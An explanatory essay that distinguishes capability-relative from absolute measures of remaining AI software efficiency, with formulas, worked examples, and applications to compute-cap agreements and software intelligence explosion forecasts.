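# Capability-relative and absolute measures of remaining AI software efficiency

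## What it means to say that AI software has room to improve

Forecasters of AI progress use "software" to mean everything other than hardware that makes AI better: learning algorithms, training data, and ways of using a trained model. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much further this software could improve before it reaches a final limit, usually in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden put the remaining room at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from when AI can first do all of AI research by itself.

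For the larger part of the range, Davidson and Houlden mean how much more capable an AI could become if its developer kept the amount of computation the same. They add in a footnote that the room for cutting the cost of a given AI could be much smaller. Because both quantities are measured in the same unit, the range can look like a forecast about cost. On that reading, sixteen orders of magnitude would mean that human-level AI would become up to ten thousand trillion times cheaper to train.

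### Compute

Researchers measure computation, or "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Davidson and Houlden, for example, assume that the human brain does the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) and that a person learns for thirty years, or about 1e9 seconds. Multiplying the two gives 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime of learning.

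Numbers this large are easier to handle as orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of 10, and 3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so a saving of 2 OOMs followed by one of 3 OOMs is a total saving of 5 OOMs, or a factor of 100,000. Differences on this scale are easy to underrate, and the ends of the 6-to-16 range differ by a factor of ten billion.

A developer uses compute to train a model and then to run it. Training compute is the total used to make the model, by adjusting its internal numbers over a great deal of data. Runtime compute is used to run the finished model, and every answer requires more of it. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company with enough computing power to train a leading model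 of the time could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

Suppose a company owns machines that perform 1e21 FLOP/s, the figure Davidson and Houlden use in their example. In ten million seconds, or nearly four months, they can perform 1e28 FLOP of training. If one copy of the trained model needs as much compute as a brain, 1e15 FLOP/s, the same machines can then run a million copies.

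A developer can to some extent trade training compute for runtime compute, or the reverse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more runtime compute. Eth and Davidson say that the first AI able to do research alone might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Davidson and Houlden, however, estimate training efficiency when they ask how far software is from its limits.

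### Software progress and effective compute

Software progress has no natural unit. Eth and Davidson ask, for example, how anyone could measure the amount of progress in ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold an informative conversation and putting it behind a simple interface. The usual solution is to measure software by the compute it saves. If last year's software needs 1e25 FLOP to reach a given capability level and this year's needs 1e24, then software has improved by a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude (OOM).

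Software progress in this sense includes new model designs, such as the move in the 2010s from LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, to the Transformer, which today's language models use. It also includes better training data, which developers get by filtering the data and having models generate some of it. People often call all this "algorithmic progress", but Anson Ho, writing in the newsletter of the AI research organisation Epoch AI, thinks the name is probably wrong because better data may account for most of the gain.

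By this measure software has improved quickly, though estimates of the rate vary. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the same capability takes 3 to 60 times less compute each year. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho gives a personal best guess of around 10 times less per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

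Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the software's efficiency relative to a stated baseline. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1e25 FLOP, and two years later trains another with 4e25 FLOP and software that is five times as efficient. The second model has 2e26 FLOP of effective compute relative to the earlier software, because the developer would have needed 2e26 physical FLOP to get an equally good model with that software. An effective compute figure is meaningful only if its baseline is stated.

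Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM), and assume that hardware and software each contributed half of AI progress. Each therefore contributed half an OOM a year, a factor of about three. Their 6 to 16 OOMs of remaining software improvement are equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent overall pace, or 12 to 32 years of software progress alone.

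### One movement of the curve, two readings

The relation between training compute and capability can be plotted on a graph, with compute on the horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, and capability on the vertical axis. If a developer trains a series of models with increasing compute but the same algorithms and type of data, the models form a rising line.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) drew such a graph from real models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard AI tests, into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They estimated the slope of the line from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe. On average, ten times more compute raised capability by about 0.39 units.

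With better software, each capability takes less compute, so the line shifts to the left. Because the line slopes upward, this shift also raises it at every level of compute, and a developer who uses the same compute as last year gets a more capable model. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the leftward shift the access effect, because more people can afford a given level of performance, and the upward shift the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* by Tucker and colleagues (2020), which described the same effects for data instead of compute. Pilz and colleagues also include the falling price of hardware, so their best-known example is in dollars. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

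OpenAI has used efficiency gains both to make models cheaper and faster and to make them more capable. Eth and Davidson describe the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a reduction in cost and increase in speed at similar performance, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an increase in capability. They note that developers are generally much more excited by increases in capability.

The figures from Ho and colleagues show that a single year of progress supports both readings. Holding compute fixed, they estimate that better software raises capability by about 0.3 units a year, the gap on their scale between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Holding capability fixed, they estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. The second number follows from the first because each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, so a gain of 0.3 units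 is worth a little under 0.8 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of about six. Both estimates are very uncertain, mostly because the three Llama families give different slopes. The capability gain ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, and the compute saving ranges from none to fiftyfold.

The conversion works because the old and new lines are parallel in the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, but real software may not behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with older and newer methods and found that the saving depended on how much compute they used. According to Ho's summary in the Epoch AI newsletter, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. These are tiny training runs by current standards, and the pattern may change at larger scales.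 If it holds, no single factor describes the Transformer's advantage, and the simple formula for effective compute does not work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that software and training compute are interchangeable only when the gain from software is the same at every scale.

Sometimes a saving in compute brings no gain in capability. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the training compute. But the small model learns from what the large one can already do. Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter that if nobody has trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, distillation lets a developer match existing models with less compute, but does not let anyone use 1e25 FLOP to train a model better than the best existing one.

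The difference matters more when the improvements are large. The compute needed for a fixed capability must eventually reach a minimum. Davidson and Houlden give the example that no software will ever make a basic calculator perform like a top human expert. We cannot infer from this minimum how capable an AI could become on a large, fixed amount of compute. Capability at fixed compute can also have a limit. Pilz and colleagues mention programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Better software can still reduce the compute they need but can hardly make them more accurate. Nobody knows where a comparable limit would lie for general intelligence.

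### Why forecasters want the number

Interest in the limits of AI software comes largely from the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress gets faster and faster while the hardware stays the same. The scenario begins with AI that can fully automate AI research and development, which Eth and Davidson call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). Davidson and Houlden suppose, for example, that ASARA can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Such systems could improve their own software, and the improved systems could then do more research.

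The loop might not speed up, because improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson show both possibilities with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (two, six, then eighteen), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last (two, three, then four and a half), each takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

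Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden include a ceiling in their model at which progress stops. In their simulation, the returns to research shrink by a fixed amount with each doubling of software and reach zero at the ceiling. A more distant ceiling lets progress accelerate for longer and level off at a higher level. They find that ten years of AI progress could fit into one year if the ceiling is more than 10 orders of magnitude away and the returns stay favourable until software is close to it. They think this is unlikely, with a probability of about 20%.

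Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from the same problem with infinite growth and estimates that software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Such estimates are rough. Davidson and Houlden say that their own figure involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the distance to the limits is an especially uncertain input to their model.

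They read the range as a measure of how capable AI could become on existing machines, because hardware is fixed in a software intelligence explosion. Ho and colleagues likewise write that gains at a fixed compute budget are especially important for this debate. Someone who wants to know how cheaply a small group could one day train a human-level system would need a different estimate, of how far the compute required for a given capability could fall.

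## Defining the two measures exactly

Two curves are enough to define both measures. Let F₀(C) be the highest capability that today's software reaches with C FLOP of training compute, and let F∗(C) be the highest capability that the best possible software reaches with the same compute. F₀ is the kind of curve Ho and colleagues drew through real models, but nobody has observed F∗. F∗ doesn't have to come from a single program, because the best way to use 1e24 FLOP may differ from the best way to use 1e28.

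Inverting a curve gives the compute that a capability requires. F₀⁻¹(K) is the least compute today's software needs to reach capability K, and F∗⁻¹(K) is the least that any possible software needs to reach it.

Capability-relative headroom compares these two amounts at one capability:

D(K) = log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(K) / F∗⁻¹(K) ]

If today's software needs 1e26 FLOP to reach K and the best possible software needs 1e24, D(K) is 2 OOMs, and the compute needed to reach K could fall a hundredfold.

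Absolute headroom starts from an amount of compute. We first find the capability that the best software reaches with it, F∗(C), and then the compute that today's software would need to match that capability:

U(C) = log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(F∗(C)) / C ]

Davidson and Houlden call absolute headroom the limit "upwards" and capability-relative headroom the limit "downwards", but give no formula for either. The formulas above and the identity below are a reconstruction from their descriptions, not a published result.

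Both curves have to count compute in the same way. Anson Ho notes in the Epoch AI newsletter that people who measure distillation typically count the compute used to train the small model but not the large model it learned from. DistilBERT's training took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, the larger model it learned from. If we include BERT's training, the total is 103% and there is no saving. Both curves also have to assume the same runtime compute, since a model that uses more of it can do more with the same training.

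### How the measures are related

Put K = F∗(C) into the formula for D. The least compute with which the best software reaches F∗(C) is C itself, so the denominator becomes C:

D(F∗(C)) = log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(F∗(C)) / C ] = U(C)

Absolute headroom is therefore capability-relative headroom measured at the highest capability that compute C can reach. On the graph, D is the horizontal distance between the curves, which can vary with capability. A forecaster measures D at today's capability, F₀(C), to find how much less compute could match today's best model, and at the higher capability F∗(C) to find how far the same compute could go.

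The derivation assumes that F∗ is still rising at C. If the best software needed only C/10 to reach the capability it has at C, then F∗⁻¹(F∗(C)) would be C/10, and absolute headroom would be 1 OOM smaller than D(F∗(C)).

The two measures agree at every level if the horizontal distance between the curves is the same everywhere. Then F∗(C) = F₀(10^g × C) for some fixed number g, and the best software always behaves like today's software with 10^g times the compute. This is the assumption behind the simple formula for effective compute. The curves are then parallel in log compute, though they need not be straight. Ho and colleagues fit parallel lines but acknowledge that software progress might change the slope instead, in which case the gain at fixed compute would depend on the compute budget.

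If the distance grows with capability, absolute headroom is larger than capability-relative headroom at today's level. The small experiments with LSTMs and Transformers suggest that the distance does grow, but it could also shrink. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, warns that software progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends the range of capabilities. It notes that effective compute does not distinguish these two kinds of progress, but uses the concept anyway as a helpful simplification.

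### A worked example

Suppose that scores on some test rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

F₀(C) = 10 × (log₁₀ C − 20)

F∗(C) = 15 × (log₁₀ C − 20)

The numbers are arbitrary. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points with today's software and 15 with the best possible software, and both score zero at 1e20 FLOP.

Suppose a developer has 1e26 FLOP. Today's software scores 60 with that compute, and the best software would score 90. Today's software would need 1e29 FLOP to score 90, so absolute headroom is 29 − 26 = 3 OOMs. The best software would need only 1e24 FLOP to score 60, so capability-relative headroom at today's level is 26 − 24 = 2 OOMs. At a score of 90, capability-relative headroom is also 3 OOMs, because today's software would need 1e29 FLOP and the best software would need 1e26.

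The vertical distance between the lines at 1e26 FLOP is 30 points. Dividing it by the slope of today's line, 10 points per OOM, gives the 3 OOMs of absolute headroom. Dividing it by the slope of the best software's line, 15 points per OOM, gives the 2 OOMs of capability-relative headroom. For any two straight lines, the ratio of absolute to capability-relative headroom equals the ratio of the best software's slope to today's slope.

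Now suppose that no software can score 60 with less than 1e25 FLOP, because the task requires a minimum amount of computation. Capability-relative headroom at a score of 60 falls from 2 OOMs to 1. Absolute headroom is still 3 OOMs, because the best software still scores 90 with 1e26 FLOP.

If there is again no minimum, but today's software levels off at 80 however much compute it gets, then it can never score 90. F₀⁻¹(90) therefore does not exist, and absolute headroom has no finite value. Capability-relative headroom at 60 is still 2 OOMs. The absolute value is missing because today's software is a poor yardstick for scores above 80. The best software's capability is not unlimited, since it is still only 30 points better at 1e26 FLOP. An estimator would do better to report the two scores here.

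The two measures also differ in whether the gains from successive improvements add up to the total gain. Suppose developers go from today's software to the best software through an intermediate version, which gains 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At a score of 60, each of the two steps saves 1 OOM, and the sum is the correct 2 OOMs. At a fixed 1e26 FLOP, the intermediate version scores 72, which today's software could match with 1.2 OOMs more compute. The best software scores 90, which the intermediate version could match with 1.5 OOMs more. These add up to 2.7 OOMs instead of the correct 3, because the 1.2 OOMs are extra compute for today's software and the 1.5 OOMs are extra compute for the intermediate version. To get the right total, we have to measure the first step at a score of 90, where it saves 1.5 OOMs.

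In the usual model, capability is the quality of the algorithms, A, multiplied by training compute, C, and the two measures agree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with a more extreme case, in which capability is min(A, C) × C. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to use them, so at fixed compute, capability stops rising at C², once A reaches C.

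In this second model, suppose today's algorithms have quality 1 and the developer has 10,000 units of compute. Today's capability is 10,000, and the best possible is 100 million. Today's algorithms would need 100 million units of compute to reach the best possible capability, so absolute headroom is 4 OOMs. The best algorithms would reach today's capability with 100 units, so capability-relative headroom is 2 OOMs. In this model, absolute headroom is double capability-relative headroom, provided that C is larger than A today. Absolute headroom grows by 1 OOM with every tenfold increase in the developer's compute.

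### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often report a software improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the compute needed to reach a given performance with the older algorithm, divided by the compute needed with the newer one. If the older algorithm needs three times as much compute, the gain is 3. Capability-relative headroom is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain that the best possible software would have over today's.

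An improvement is scale-independent if its gain is the same at every amount of compute, so one measurement is enough to determine the gain. Forethought's example of a scale-dependent improvement is an algorithm with a gain of 2 at 1e15 FLOP and 1,000 at 1e25 FLOP. Researchers have to test such an algorithm at many scales to know its gain.

When a gain depends on scale, a gain reported at a single amount of compute may describe either measure, depending on which software used that compute. In the worked example, if today's software used 1e26 FLOP, the best software could match the result with 1e24 FLOP. The gain is 100, and its logarithm is the capability-relative headroom. If the best software used 1e26 FLOP instead, today's software would need 1e29 FLOP to match the result. The gain is then 1,000, and its logarithm is the absolute headroom.

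The gain also depends on the older algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that progress from scale-dependent improvements can look unbounded relative to one algorithm and non-existent relative to another. "Today's software" in F₀ must therefore refer to particular software at a particular date.

### Why "capability per FLOP" needs a scale

If absolute headroom were defined as the possible increase in capability per FLOP, its value would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for capability. In the worked example, the score at 1e26 FLOP goes from 60 to 90, so capability per FLOP rises by a factor of 1.5. If the test's designers had added 100 points to every score, the scores would be 160 and 190, and the factor would be about 1.2. If they had instead reported 10 to the power of a tenth of the score, the results would be a million and a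 billion, and the factor would be 1,000. All three scales put every model in the same order, and nothing about the models makes one of them the true scale.

D and U do not have this problem, because they compare amounts of compute at equal capability. Two models that tie on one of these scales tie on all three. Replacing F₀ and F∗ with g(F₀) and g(F∗), where g is any increasing function, leaves F₀⁻¹(F∗(C)) the same. Curves that are parallel in log compute also stay parallel.

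The choice of scale still matters when it changes the order of the models. A test of programming and a test of translation may rank the same models differently, and the headroom for each may differ. Davidson and Houlden treat capability as a single number for how good an AI is at AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the economy, and allows for software progress that raises the narrow ones much more. If that happens, absolute headroom could be large for AI research but small for most other work.

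Nobody has trained a model with 1e29 FLOP, so estimating what today's software would do with that much compute requires extending its curve beyond the data. This is easiest on a capability scale where the curve is roughly straight. Ho suggests two such scales in the Epoch AI newsletter. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The other is the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Accuracy on a single benchmark fits a straight line less well because it cannot exceed 100%.

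### Three units for a gain in capability

Forecasters express a gain in capability as equivalent training compute, an equivalent number of parallel copies, or points on a benchmark index. The resulting numbers can be very different.

The unit of U is equivalent training compute, which requires no judgement about how useful the extra capability is. Forecasters can also use it for hardware. Forethought's essay on physical limits compares its estimate of about 12 OOMs from software with about 2 OOMs from better chips of the current kind, or about 6 OOMs if chips approach Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of computation. Adding the hardware and software gains is exact only if the curves are parallel. In the worked example, a developer with 2 OOMs more compute would have absolute headroom of 4 OOMs instead of 3, so the combined gain would be 6 OOMs, not 5.

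Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies in their simulation of a software intelligence explosion. In the simplest case, software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI. They also convert gains in capability and thinking speed into copies. If a more capable AI speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would, they count that as one doubling of software. This measure suits a model of research at an AI company with fixed hardware, where what matters is how much research the AIs do.

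Davidson and Houlden estimate that training a model with twice the effective compute is as useful as doubling the number of copies twice. This rate is partly a guess. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. At a rate of 2, the 3 OOMs of absolute headroom in the worked example, or about ten doublings of training compute, equal about twenty doublings of copies, or 6 OOMs. The number of OOMs doubles only because the unit has changed.

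Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* imply a somewhat lower rate. The paper multiplies the number of AI researchers by their capability raised to the power γ, and puts γ at 0.15 to 0.3. It estimates that 1% more training compute raises capability by about 6.5%. Multiplying 6.5 by γ gives about 1 to 2, so doubling training compute would be worth about one to two doublings of the number of copies. The paper cautions that its range for γ combines two studies of different tasks and model generations.

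The number is much smaller if we count only actual copies of today's model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. A model half the size therefore needs half the data, so it takes half as much compute to run but a quarter as much to train. Davidson and Houlden conclude that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four, since some improvements reduce training and running compute equally. The 2 OOMs of capability-relative headroom in the worked example would then let the developer run 10 to 100 times as many copies of a model that scores 60.

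How many copies a capability gain is worth also depends on how well copies work in parallel. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast. An AI capable enough to double the pace would therefore be worth as much as running about ten times as many copies of the weaker AI. If a problem is too hard for weaker researchers however many there are, no number of weaker copies is equivalent to an AI that can solve it.

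A developer would probably not use a large software gain only to run more copies of its AI. Davidson and Houlden cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a million-fold increase in effective compute might give a developer 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. They estimate that the increase in capability would be nearly three times the gap between a median and a top technical expert at a leading AI company.

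Points on a benchmark index measure the vertical distance between the curves. In the worked example this distance is 30 points, even if today's software levels off at 80. But a point means little to someone who does not know the index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The paper estimates that capability, measured as the exponential of the ECI, rises 6.5% for each 1% increase in training compute. This is about 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a gap of 16 points corresponds to a little over 1 OOM.

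The 6.5 depends on this choice of scale. If the paper had used the exponential of twice the ECI, the figure would be 13 and γ would be half as large, but their product, which determines how much research the AIs do, would be the same.

Dividing ECI points by 15 gives an amount of compute for existing software, which is what absolute headroom requires. Calculating how much compute the best software would save at today's capability also requires the slope of that software's line, which nobody knows.

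## Choosing the measure that fits the question

The right measure depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. To forecast how widely a dangerous capability will spread, we hold the capability fixed and estimate how far the compute it requires could fall. Forecasting what a company could build with the chips it already has means holding compute fixed and estimating how far capability could rise. Using the wrong measure can produce an error of orders of magnitude unless the curves relating compute to capability are parallel for today's software and the best possible software.

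### The access effect and the performance effect

Better efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance developers can get from a given budget (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues worked out what these effects mean for developers with different budgets.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" gives the example of a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large company can do so first, then the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then, the large company can train much more capable models. The access effect determines when the others reach a given capability, and the performance effect determines how far the leader has advanced by then.

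Capability-relative headroom at capability K is how much further software alone could extend the access effect at K. Absolute headroom at compute C is how much further software alone could extend the performance effect at C, converted into compute. Both measures exclude falling chip prices, which Pilz and colleagues include.

If a developer's system already performs as well as it usefully can, as programs that read handwritten digits do, absolute headroom at that developer's compute is close to zero. Capability-relative headroom could still be several orders of magnitude, and smaller developers could catch up. So we can't assume absolute headroom is the larger of the two.

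### Who else could train a model, and how long a legal cap would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a legal cap on training compute. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under their agreement, led by the United States and China, nobody could train a model with more than 1e24 FLOP. Training runs between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned more than 16 connected Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 1e22 FLOP and two years to perform 1e24.

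Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. So they use compute as a proxy, which gets worse as software improves. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3e24 FLOP to train. After one year at that rate, a developer could train an equally good model within the 1e24 FLOP cap. A capability that needs 1e26 FLOP today would come within the cap in a little over four years.

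To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. This is one reason their agreement also restricts AI research, a measure they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring must cover more and more compute, or cover a large amount from the start.

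The threefold rate tells us when a capability would come within the cap if the trend lasted. Capability-relative headroom tells us whether the trend can last that long. A capability K that today's software reaches with F₀⁻¹(K) FLOP stays permanently out of reach under a cap of L FLOP if

D(K) < log₁₀[ F₀⁻¹(K) / L ]

Suppose K needs 1e26 FLOP today, which is 2 OOMs above the cap. If D(K) is 1 OOM, no software will ever reach K with less than 1e25 FLOP, and the cap works indefinitely. If D(K) is 3 OOMs, the compute needed could eventually fall to 1e23 FLOP, and regulators would have to lower the cap below that. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission update its compute thresholds without full approval from Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

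Using absolute headroom here could make a workable cap look unworkable. Davidson and Houlden suppose that a developer trains ASARA, the AI that can automate AI research, with 1e28 FLOP, and they put absolute headroom at 6 to 16 OOMs from that point. If we misread this range as a fall in the compute needed for ASARA, the requirement drops to between 1e22 and 1e12 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could then train ASARA in a week if it took 1e22 FLOP, and in less than a ten-thousandth of a second if it took 1e12. Davidson and Houlden rule out reductions this extreme, saying that nobody could train human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses for one forward pass, the calculation that produces a single word or part of a word.

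The same mistake can be less obvious. In the worked example from the previous section, today's software gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute and the best possible software gains 15, both starting from zero at 1e20 FLOP. Suppose a score of 70 is dangerous and compute is capped at 1e24 FLOP. Today's software needs 1e27 FLOP to score 70, which is 3 OOMs above the cap. A forecaster who used the 3 OOMs of absolute headroom that we found at 1e26 FLOP would expect better software to lower this requirement to the cap. But the best possible software still needs about 4.6e24 FLOP, only 2.3 OOMs less than today's, so it can't score 70 within the cap.

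Absolute headroom does answer a related question, which is how capable a model trained legally at the cap could become. For that, we have to measure it at the cap of 1e24 FLOP, not at a leading developer's compute. In the example, absolute headroom at the cap is 2 OOMs, which raises the best score there from 40 to 60, still short of 70.

Neither measure covers every way capabilities spread. Both assume a fixed amount of runtime compute, but people can make a trained model more capable by running it for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the gaps in training thresholds, along with distillation and fine-tuning (further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original compute). Scher and colleagues therefore propose a separate limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training of existing models. People can also use a capable model without training one, by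 buying access to it, downloading it if its developer has published it, or stealing it.

Secrecy can slow the spread of efficiency improvements. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers may have to rediscover unpublished improvements before they can train an equally good model with less compute.

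A cap on compute might also slow the software progress that undermines it, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes. Forethought argues that the threefold rate is less reliable if most past improvements worked better at larger scales. In that case, a cap would last longer than Scher and colleagues expect.

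### How capable an AI a fixed stock of chips could produce

A developer's chips determine how many FLOP it can perform per second, but measuring absolute headroom requires a total number of FLOP. In Davidson and Houlden's example, the developer's machines perform 1e28 FLOP in nearly four months of training. A full year of training would give about three times as many, or half an OOM more. Using half the chips to run existing models would halve the total. An estimate of absolute headroom therefore has to include the assumed training time and the share of chips used for training.

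The likely error here is to treat a minimum amount of training compute as a limit on capability. Suppose a forecaster decides that no software could train ASARA with less than 1e24 FLOP, the estimated compute of a human lifetime of learning. If training ASARA initially takes 1e28 FLOP, that leaves 4 OOMs of capability-relative headroom. It does not follow that software on the developer's existing chips can improve by only 4 OOMs. That would require the best possible AI trained with 1e28 FLOP to be no better than one the starting software could produce with 1e32. The developer has ten thousand times the minimum compute for ASARA, and the best use of it may be to train something far more capable than a human.

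Some policies depend on both measures. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their best models to protect others, for example by finding security flaws before people with weaker models can exploit them. To judge how long this would work, a government would need capability-relative headroom to estimate what attackers could afford to train, and absolute headroom to estimate how capable the defenders' models could be by then. Pilz and colleagues caution that a more capable model may not be enough in biology, where even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

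### How many copies of a model the chips could run

The number of copies is the FLOP/s available divided by the FLOP/s that each copy needs. To estimate how far this number could rise, we need a capability-relative measure for runtime compute:

R(K) = log₁₀[ r₀(K) / r∗(K) ]

Here r₀(K) is the FLOP/s that today's software needs to run one copy with capability K at a given speed, and r∗(K) is the least that any software would need. If R(K) is 2 OOMs, the same chips could eventually run a hundred times as many copies.

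D(K) can't substitute for R(K). A smaller model also needs less training data, so shrinking a model cuts training compute by a larger factor than runtime compute. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, a fourfold gain in training efficiency corresponds to a twofold to fourfold gain in runtime efficiency. Measured in orders of magnitude, the runtime gain is between half the training gain and all of it.

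Suppose the developer with 1e21 FLOP/s can run a million copies of ASARA, and the compute needed to train ASARA then falls by 4 OOMs. Applying the training figure directly gives ten billion copies. Using the conversion gives between 100 million and ten billion, so the direct answer could be up to a hundred times too high.

Some improvements fall outside that range. Developers can remove parts of a trained model, store its numbers less precisely or reuse earlier calculations, all of which make the model cheaper to run but not to train. A method that lets a model of the same size learn as much from a quarter of the data cuts the cost of training by three quarters, but it doesn't make the model cheaper to run unless the developer uses the saving to train a smaller model on more data.

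Software can be far less efficient than the brain in training without being any less efficient in running. In Davidson and Houlden's example, software would have to improve by 4 OOMs to match the brain's training efficiency, but it already matches the brain's running efficiency, because a copy of ASARA does as much useful work per FLOP as a human expert's brain. These are assumptions for a rough calculation, and the brain isn't the limit for either kind of efficiency.

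The difference also matters for the compute cap. *The Closing Window* notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the kind of chip used for AI) to train but only a few to run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen H100s would need about 20,000 years to perform the 1e28 FLOP of training for ASARA. If someone gave the chips' owner a trained model, the same chips could run about 16 copies of it, counting only FLOP and allowing 1e15 FLOP/s for each. A cap that makes training impossible for such an owner does not stop them from running a model that already exists, and any improvement in runtime efficiency lets them run more copies.

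### How long a software intelligence explosion could continue

A software intelligence explosion takes place on fixed hardware, so absolute headroom is again the relevant limit. Davidson and Houlden's simulation combines this limit with the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows down once r falls below 1.

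Their median starting value for r is 1.2, and r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so it reaches 1 after software has covered one sixth of the distance. With 11 OOMs of headroom, the middle of their range, progress speeds up for a little under 2 OOMs and then slows over the remaining 9. If r starts at 2.4, progress speeds up for more than half the distance, or about 6.4 OOMs.

Now suppose a forecaster enters 4 OOMs because the compute needed to train human-level AI can fall only ten-thousandfold. With r starting at 1.2, progress speeds up for only about 0.7 OOMs, a factor of less than five. Total progress stops at 4 OOMs instead of 11, or four years' worth of recent AI progress instead of eleven. The forecaster would predict a much smaller explosion because of a limit on reducing training compute that may not apply to capability.

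The headroom must also be in the simulation's unit, equivalent parallel copies, so a figure in training compute needs converting first.

A different model of the explosion could require a different measure. If the AIs only found ways to run more copies of themselves and never trained a more capable successor, the limit would be R(K), the headroom for runtime compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r would be about 1 to 2 counting only these efficiency gains, so progress might still speed up.

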